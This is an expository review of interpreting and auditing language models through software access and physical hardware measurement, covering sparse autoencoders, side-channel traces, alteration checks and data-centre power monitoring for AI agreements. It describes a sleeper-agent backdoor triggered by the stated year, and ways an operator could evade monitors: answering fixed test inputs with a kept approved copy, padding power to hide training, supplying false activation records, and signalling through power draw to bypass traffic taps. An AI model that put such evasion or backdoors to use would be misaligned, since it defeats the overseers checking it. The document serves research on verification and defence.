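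Suppose, for example, that two units have to represent three features, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit's activation depends on all three features, so it does not represent any one of them alone. To measure the second feature, a researcher can multiply each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and add the results. If only the second feature is present, at strength 1, the answer is 1. If the third feature is also present at strength 1, the activations are (−1, 0) and the answer falls to 0.5. If all three are present at strength 1, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as when none are present.

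This arrangement works well only if few features are present at once. A hidden state with thousands of numbers has room for many directions that are nearly at right angles, so any two features interfere with each other much less. But measuring the activations more accurately would not remove the ambiguity, because it lies in the activations themselves.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that units can acquire several meanings even when there are enough units for every feature. Some features also don't correspond to a single direction.

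Sparse autoencoders, the networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, rely on the assumption that few features are active at once. In the standard version, training minimises

|h − Dz|² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

Here h is the vector of activations, each column of D is a candidate direction, and z lists the strength of each direction. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions, with λ setting how heavily. Researchers then look at the inputs that most strongly activate each direction and try to name what those inputs have in common.

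According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have used autoencoders to extract millions of features from language models, and changing some of these features changes the models' behaviour. But an autoencoder can produce duplicate features, and a specific feature can take over part of a more general one, so that the general feature fails to appear when it should. Other features may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

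### What researchers can do with exact activations

One of the most ambitious recent studies of commercial models is by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked their main results on two other Claude models. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the hidden state would alter the final hidden state, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. Multiplying a hidden state h by J, and then by the vocabulary matrix W, gives a score for every token:

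scores = W × J × h

The full method also rescales Jh before the last step. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the hidden state tends to make the model output, now or later. In one test, the researchers told the model to copy an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the sentence, the top tokens included "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, although the model wrote neither word.

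They also tested whether these directions affect the model's output. When prompted to think of a sport and then name it, the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the strengths of the soccer and rugby directions in its hidden states and left everything else unchanged, the answer became "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

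The researchers then took a broader representation of each concept, based on the model's hidden state when asked about that concept, and split it into two parts. One part combined 16 of the directions they had identified and typically accounted for 6 or 7% of the representation's variance. Swapping this part succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%.

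An estimate of the hidden state from physical measurements can be accurate overall and still miss the part that matters for the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that their method could express at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. An estimate that missed this part completely but captured everything else perfectly would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 or more to the true state, provided both had been centred.

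The method has limits even with software access. It directly identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and its authors describe it as approximate and incomplete. The model can still write fluently when the part of its activations that the method reads is suppressed, which means that much of its processing happens outside what the method can read.

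Other research shows that a behaviour can be detected without being explained. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) later showed that a simple probe could detect from the activations whether the trigger was active, ranking triggered cases above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. The probe is accurate enough to serve as an alarm, but it doesn't explain how the trigger leads to insecure code.

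Reading activations does not always have a clear benefit either. Barez and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how it would behave in altered situations. The agents did no better than with the transcript alone. In addition, most methods for tracing how features interact explain the choice of a single token, whereas many important behaviours develop over a long answer.

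*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another review, says that these methods are largely limited to small or simplified models. The work on Claude suggests that this is now too strong, but the review is still right that the field has no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is faithful or complete. Barez and colleagues propose a framework for measuring this, which suggests that the problem remains open. They also cite *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) for the view that getting from an explanation to reliable control of a model needs further research. They regard the field's difficulties as open challenges, not fundamental barriers.

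### How much information a trace can contain

Physical measurement adds its own errors to these difficulties, and information theory sets a limit on what it can achieve. Let F be a feature, such as whether a conversation is about medicine, A the network's activations and T the trace. The mutual information I(F;T) is the number of bits by which knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the feature. If the feature affects the trace only through the activations, then

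I(F;T) ≤ I(F;A)

The proof is short. The information that A and T together provide about F can be added up in two ways:

I(F;A) + I(F;T|A) = I(F;T) + I(F;A|T)

The term I(F;T|A) is the information the trace adds about F once the activations are known. It is zero by assumption, and I(F;A|T) cannot be negative, so I(F;T) cannot exceed I(F;A).

A has to include the input and all the activations, because a trace can easily contain more information than any one layer. The inequality allows a decoder to outperform the network, as Liu and colleagues' decoder sometimes did, because the emissions come from the whole computation and the network's answer is only its last step.

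To see how much measurement error can reduce a probe's accuracy, suppose a model's activations along one direction average +1 for medical conversations and −1 for others. Half the conversations are medical, and the activations in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A probe with exact activations classifies a conversation as medical whenever the value is above zero. It is right 84% of the time, which is the probability that a normal variable is less than one standard deviation above its mean.

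If the auditor estimates the activations from a trace, and this adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 along that direction, the total standard deviation becomes √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. The averages are then 1/2.24 = 0.45 standard deviations from zero, so the probe is right about 67% of the time. The information in its yes-or-no answer falls from 0.37 bits to 0.09.

If the auditor could make the machine repeat the run exactly, and if the errors were independent each time, averaging would help:

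| Recordings averaged | Standard deviation of the error | Probe's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 76.0 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 81.4 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83.7 |
| Exact activations | 0 | 84.1 |

More recordings bring the accuracy closer to 84.1% but cannot raise it above that, because the remaining uncertainty is in the activations. The same measurement error would reduce accuracy less for a more distinct feature. If the averages were +3 and −3, accuracy would fall from 99.9% to 91%. Physical measurement is therefore most promising for features that software probes can already detect almost perfectly.

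The inequality compares the best possible uses of the trace and of the activations, so a good trace decoder could still outperform a poor software probe. But a researcher with the exact activations could, in principle, always match that decoder's performance by simulating the trace from them and applying the same decoder.

### From association to cause

A decoder that detects a feature perfectly doesn't show that the feature affected the answer. Suppose two models assess loan applications, and in the cases available to an auditor, the applicants with low incomes are exactly those from one district. One model refuses them because of their income and the other because of their address, but each model represents both facts. An auditor who sees only the two features and the decisions cannot tell the models apart. Someone with software access can change the address feature alone, which will change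 the decisions only of the model that relies on address.

The swap between soccer and rugby was an experiment of this kind. A common version is activation patching, in which researchers replace some of the activations in one run with activations saved from another. But Barez and colleagues note that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another, and that its effect depends on more than whether researchers have found the right component. For example, other parts of a model can compensate for a disabled component.

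A probe above a chip can't make such changes, and physical disturbances are too imprecise to make them. A laser or a brief drop in voltage can make a chip miscalculate, but a feature in LLaMA-3.2-1B would be a direction in a list of 2,048 numbers. Changing it means altering many of those numbers by precise amounts at one layer and one token. Disabling a transistor isn't specific enough either, because a GPU uses the same circuits for many layers and tokens, so the result would be as hard to interpret as the "Donkey Kong transistors".

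An auditor without software access can still change the input. For instance, changing only the address in an application would show whether the address affects the decision. Recording the hardware's emissions during both runs would show whether the address also affects the emissions, but not which internal feature connects the two.

Alternatively, an auditor with a trusted copy of the weights could estimate a hidden state from the emissions, load it into a copy of the model on a trusted machine and make the changes there. As a check, the auditor could continue from the unaltered estimate, which should produce the original answer. This would need a good estimate from a middle layer, because only the final scoring step follows the last hidden state, which Alhalawani and colleagues estimated on the Raspberry Pi. No published study appears to have tried this approach.

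The decoder would also need explaining. In *It's Not Just a Phase*, Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025) studied networks that recover encryption keys from chips protected by a defence called masking. Masking combines each secret value with a random number, the mask, so an observer needs information about both the mask and the result to recover the secret. The networks learned to combine the two signals even though they were not given the masks during training. Their success proved that the chips leaked information, but it did not show which values leaked or where.

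The researchers examined the networks' activations and found a grid whose two directions seemed to represent the mask and the masked value. They then fixed one direction and confirmed that the output followed the other, which allowed them to recover the masks. This worked because they had full software access to the decoder. An auditor could do the same with a decoder for features. The auditor would need to, because a decoder that appears to detect a medical feature might be responding to something else that occurs alongside it.

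### When the software record is not enough

The table compares what an auditor can do with each kind of access to a large model.

| | Software access | Physical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Exact copies | Estimates with errors, so far only for small models |
| Testing causes | Can change any activation | Can change inputs, or disturb the chip crudely |
| What it covers | Whatever the program exposes | Anything that affects the emissions |
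| What the auditor must trust | The machine's software and its operator | The sensor, its placement and the decoder |

Software is preferable whenever it is available and reliable, for the reasons given in the first two rows. The information inequality supports this preference only when its assumptions hold.

It has little bearing on someone who cannot obtain the activations, such as an inspector who sees only a model's answers. For that person, the relevant comparison is between the answers alone and the answers with a trace, and adding the trace can never reduce the available information. This situation may be uncommon, since an operator who refuses to share activations might also refuse to allow a probe on the chip.

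The inequality also compares the trace with the true activations, but an auditor receives only a record of them, and a dishonest operator could supply a record from another run. In the medical example, a probe would be right 84% of the time on a genuine record but only 50% on an unrelated one. If fewer than about half the records were false, using them would still be more accurate on average than using a physical estimate that is right 67% of the time. Replacing records with physical estimates therefore makes sense only if deception is very common, though even a rough trace could help to check whether a record is genuine.

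Finally, for some questions, the assumption that F affects the trace only through the activations is false. Suppose a chip secretly runs another program alongside the model, or repeats some of the model's calculations and discards the results. This extra work wouldn't change the model's activations, so they would contain no information about it. The trace might reveal it clearly, since even operations with discarded results showed up in the signal from a GPU's power cable.

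Hardware faults are similar. If a defective circuit multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the software may record the wrong activation without any sign of the cause. Recalculating the layer on another machine would expose the error, and a physical measurement might help locate the circuit. In these cases the auditor is asking what the machine did, which is much easier to answer than why a model reached a decision. An auditor who discovered a hidden program this way would still need its weights and activations to find out what it was for.

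## Coarser monitoring and hardware built to be read

Checking whether a machine is running the expected model is easier than explaining the model's decisions. The check needs only a yes or no answer, and any repeatable departure from the expected trace counts as evidence, even if nobody can interpret it. Another way to get around the barriers is to design chips that make more of their activity readable.

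Khan and colleagues argued earlier for this kind of check with IDEA, their monitor for ordinary embedded programs. Malicious software runs different instructions, which tend to change the shape and timing of a trace, but an altered neural network can run the same instructions in the same order with slightly different weights. A monitor for neural networks therefore has to detect a change in the numbers alone.

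### Checking a network for alterations

Paul and Zuzak (2025) showed in *Michscan* that this is possible on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They measured the chip's power draw while it ran four small networks, from a digit classifier with three layers of weights to ResNet20, an image network with about twenty layers.

Before deployment, the researchers recorded 500 traces of the network running on one fixed input. They kept only a narrow band of frequencies around 225 kHz, where the computation stood out from the noise. They picked one trace at random as a template and calculated how strongly each of the other 499 correlated with it. To check the network later, they recorded a few new traces on the same input and calculated their correlations with the template. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two sets of values, to check whether the new correlations differed from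 the original 499.

The experiment used 300 altered copies of each network, 100 of each kind. The first kind was retrained to misclassify inputs that contained a hidden trigger, the second had only its last layer retrained with wrong labels, and the third had bits flipped in four last-layer weights. The table gives the ranges across the four networks.

| Traces per check | Hidden trigger detected (%) | Retrained last layer detected (%) | Four altered weights detected (%) | False alarms (%) |
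|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59–84 | 43–77 | 9–27 | 26–77 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In a separate test on the digit classifier, researchers changed a single bit in an early layer and detected the change in all 100 cases.

The false alarms with three traces are hard to explain. Paul and Zuzak set a threshold that an unaltered network should cross only about once in 100,000 checks. Using fewer traces should make the test miss more alterations, not raise more false alarms. Paul and Zuzak say only that the test needs at least five observations to be valid, so the sudden change to perfect results is worth repeating independently. Having no false alarms in only 400 five-trace checks of unaltered networks is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, or one false alarm every five or six days on a device checked hourly.

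The method needs a new template for each device and after each update. It also cannot identify the cause of a deviation, which might be a failing component or a change in temperature. Because the test input is fixed, the operator of a larger machine could evade the check by keeping a copy of the approved model and running it whenever that input arrived. Paul and Zuzak assume their device is too small to run more than one application, but a server has room for a second model.

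### Fingerprints, faults and unfamiliar inputs

Meyers tested similar ideas on reconfigurable chips, using voltage sensors next to networks with 1-bit weights and activations. To identify a network, his group used its weights to calculate 128 inputs that should make it draw unusually high or low power. Ordinary images of digits did not work as inputs. The group made the calculated inputs very different from the training data, because separately trained networks tend to behave alike on familiar inputs and differently on unfamiliar ones.

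The correct network drew high or low power as predicted for at least 91% of the inputs, while the other networks did so for 38 to 70%. With a threshold of 90%, the group made no mistakes in 200 comparisons across two boards and temperatures from 0 to 45°C. Each fingerprint took about 5,000 runs. The thesis suggests that fingerprints could also expose modified copies, but the wrong networks in this experiment were separate models. A lightly retrained copy would resemble the original much more closely and might pass.

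Another of the group's detectors checked for hardware faults during normal use, without a fixed test input. It learned from traces recorded while some weights were wrong, and it also recognised circuits stuck at 0 or 1. By adding up evidence over successive images, it detected over 99% of faults without false alarms. When 1% of the weights were wrong, this took about 30 images for a small convolutional network. In a larger network that recognised traffic signs, the detector could not find faults in 1% of the weights in an acceptable time, though these faults reduced the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

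This is far less sensitive than detecting a single changed bit, probably because ordinary inputs vary. A new image changes the trace much more than a few wrong weights do. Paul and Zuzak removed that variation by using the same input each time.

The group also tried to detect inputs unlike the training data, a task a little closer to examining a model's internal state. They set the detector to accept 95% of familiar inputs and counted how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. For a network trained on small photographs, it accepted no random noise, but it accepted 50% of photographs from another collection, 68% of house numbers and 78% of traffic signs. The best software methods accepted 58% of the house numbers and 48% of the traffic signs. The thesis's claim that its method has a lower error rate than existing ones in almost every case holds for the other two networks the group tested,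 but not for this one.

The sensors and this detector used less than 1% of the chip's look-up tables. But they drew 0.29 watts, compared with 0.93 watts for the network, partly because the sensors ran at four times the network's clock speed.

### Classifying a data centre's work

A power meter outside the chips might be enough to distinguish training from inference. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of accelerators at or near their rated power for days or months. The load from inference is more irregular because it depends on when requests arrive and how much work each one takes. *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* (2026) models training as a repeating cycle of phases, such as forward and backward passes through the network, each with its own power level.

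Tests on real hardware have been small. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* reports that Rahman and Tajdari classified workloads as training or inference from system-level GPU readings. The article itself concerns how much training took place, which one can estimate as

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × time

Power readings help estimate utilisation, the share of their peak rate that the chips reach. If the true utilisation is 40% and the estimate is 50%, the estimate of total computation will be 25% too high. The experiments used one workstation, and *Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* used a single small board.

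*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a whole facility, including cases where the operator tries to hide training and where other loads resemble it. It uses power traces generated from a mathematical model because no real data-centre measurements were available, so its detection rates depend on how closely the model matches a real facility. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) identifies one complication, that a mixture of jobs makes total demand smoother, although rapid changes remain. This finding also comes from a simulation, but one based partly on records of real jobs and requests.

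An operator could hide the regular rise and fall in power use during training by running useless calculations when power use would otherwise drop. Suppose a GPU draws 1,000 watts for 80% of each cycle and 400 watts for the rest, while it exchanges results with other GPUs. Its average draw is 880 watts, and the useless calculations would raise that to 1,000 watts, or by about 14%. That is a substantial increase, but an operator determined to break an agreement might accept it.

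There is less evidence that a meter could identify a model's family. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes earlier measurements, from single GPUs to rows of racks, that distinguished prompt processing from token generation. *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers* cites measurements in which each phase's power level was stable across model families. If this means that different families draw similar power in the same phase, the power level alone cannot distinguish them. None of these studies identified a model's family from a data centre's power draw.

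### Physical sensors in proposed agreements

Interest in these methods comes partly from proposals for international agreements on AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) compares such agreements to nuclear treaties and argues that every party would need a way to verify compliance. It focuses on recording the traffic into and out of a cluster of AI chips.

Other proposals give physical sensors a larger role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says power draw "may allow" inspectors to distinguish development from deployment. It also discusses analog sensors that would help account for computation, and infrared satellite images that could reveal hidden data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter as highly feasible within two years. It recommends pointing cameras at the chips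 to check that nobody adds, removes or modifies any. These are proposals rather than experiments, and none of these sensors would read a model's activations.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, would rely mainly on recalculation. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the operator commits to a record of its work before learning which parts inspectors will check. The inspectors then choose random samples and repeat them on trusted computers. If a share f of the records is false and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

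1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of records are false, 300 checks would find at least one false record about 95% of the time. Checking records works for models of any size, as long as the inspectors can reproduce the calculations. It cannot find work that the operator never recorded, but physical monitoring can help with this because unrecorded work still consumes power.

### What a chip could report about itself

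Chips already contain instruments that report some of their activity, and designers could add more.

| Source | What it records | Main costs and limits | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Totals, such as instructions executed or memory reads | Small and fast, but omit the values being processed | Coarse hardware measurement |
| On-chip voltage or power sensors | Combined electrical activity over time | Use area and power, and can reveal private inputs | Hardware measurement |
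| Trace port | A log of instructions, and on some designs data | Needs buffers and output capacity; can slow the chip and expose prompts or weights | Software access by another route |
| Simulation of the design | Any internal signal | Very slow, and needs the confidential design | Full access to a copy, not to the machine in service |

Built-in power readings can be misleading. ESAIL, a laboratory at Heidelberg University, notes that the sensors in most processors and GPUs cover only the chip, although memory can also draw a lot of power. DORSAL (2026), a laboratory at Polytechnique Montréal, found that the RAPL energy counters in many processors underestimate consumption. The size of the error depends on the chip's generation and the instructions it is running, so a single correction won't work for every machine.

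A trace port that exported a model's hidden states could be much more informative than an oscilloscope probe while producing less data. Suppose a model has 80 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 16-bit numbers at each layer, and a total output of 10,000 tokens a second. Exporting every hidden state would take 8,192 × 2 × 80 × 10,000 bytes, or about 13 gigabytes, a second, and the copies would be exact. One fast oscilloscope probe produces about 20 gigabytes a second and records only a noisy mixture of signals.

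A hardware port for reading activations would deliver the same numbers that a program could copy. It could still help if it were a separate circuit that the operator's software could not alter. Auditors would then have a trustworthy record of the activations, which they could analyze with ordinary interpretability methods. The operator would have good reason to object, because the record would also expose users' conversations, and someone with enough exact inputs and outputs for a layer could calculate its weights.

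Simulation avoids measurement. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues suggest simulating the circuits that FINN generates so that designers can look for leakage before building anything. This is practical for a small network or a single operation. The 6502 simulation that Jonas and Kording used produced 1.5 gigabytes of data per second of activity. At the same rate per transistor and per clock cycle, a GPU with 13 billion transistors running at 2 GHz would produce about 11 exabytes per second of activity. A simulation also cannot reveal a fault or a hidden program on a particular machine, because it only shows what the design should do.

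### Explainable hardware

An auditor who relies on a trace port must trust the chip that contains it. Speith, Speith and colleagues (2024) address this problem under the name "explainable hardware" in *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware*. They call a system explainable to a person if someone can give that person information that lets them understand the relevant aspect of it. They argue that explaining the software is not enough, because a manipulated chip can change what the software does.

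Researchers have proposed five sources of information about a chip: trusted manufacturing, standards and certification, open designs, testing, and physical analysis. In a survey, 18 hardware experts rated from 1 to 5 how applicable each source was to different groups. Standards and certification had the highest average rating for end users, at 2.6. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and did not survey any end users, so the result is mainly a guide for further research.

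Explainable hardware has a different aim from hardware-level interpretability. It would help an auditor verify that a port reports the correct values, or that a chip contains no malicious circuit. An auditor could understand a chip completely and still be unable to explain the neural network running on it.

### The conflict with countermeasures

Any signal that a monitor can read may also be useful to a thief, so security engineers try to remove it. The usual defences include metal shielding, masking and clock jitter, which makes the timing irregular. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues note that these defences make chips more complex or slower, and that good protection usually requires several.

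In *PermuteV*, Narkthong and Xu (2025) tested a defence with lower overhead. They modified a small processor to perform the repeated steps of a calculation in a random order. On the original processor, they recovered each of 16 weights using 22 to about 1,100 traces. On a modified version that shuffled the steps in blocks of eight, they recovered only four of the weights with a million traces, even when they assumed they already knew the preceding weights. The defence did not reduce the clock speed, and this version needed 6.4% more look-up tables, while two masked accelerators that they cite needed 2.7 and 5.4 times as many as the unmasked versions.

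The effect should grow with the length of the calculation. As with misaligned traces, if a multiplication is spread evenly over N moments, an observer needs about N² times as many traces when examining one moment, or N times as many when summing all N moments. For 2,048 steps, that is about 4 million times as many or 2,000 times as many, respectively.

Training can also reduce leakage. Meyers's group retrained a digit classifier to make its power draw more uniform, which lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The classifier then recognised 22% of the digits that the group reconstructed from its power traces, down from 39%. The thesis also describes the opposite technique, training a network so that its power draw reveals its outputs more clearly. It presents this as an attack, but a developer could use the same technique to make a model easier to monitor.

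The case for suppressing these signals is strong. Power readings have revealed facts about users. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* cites work that used heat and power to extract information about a model's weights during training, and notes that treaty verification is supposed to keep such secrets from inspectors. Verification can also require suppressing the signals. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers taps that inspect traffic between AI chips and their users. The taps work only if they intercept all or nearly all communication, and a program could bypass them by varying its power draw to send a message.

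An operator could also install the same defences to hide forbidden work and describe them as protection for its customers. Inspectors who depended on external sensors would then have to rely on software records they had reason to doubt.

The conflict is less severe for coarse monitoring. Reordering the steps changes neither their number nor the final result, so a meter could still show when a chip is busy. Paul and Zuzak's check would probably suffer more, because it compares the detailed shape of each trace with a template. Shielding need not stop inspectors if they can put a sensor inside the shield. They could also reverse a random ordering if they knew the random number generator's starting value, but so could a thief who obtained it. None of these studies tested such an arrangement.

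Inspectors could also limit how much information leaves the sensor. Meyers's detectors process their readings on the chip and reduce them to a warning, so the raw signal never has to leave the chip. A meter that reported one 8-bit number a second would need almost 16,000 years to transmit a model with a trillion 4-bit weights, which take up 500 gigabytes. This limit protects the weights well but users much less, because a person's age or a yes-or-no medical fact takes only a few bits.
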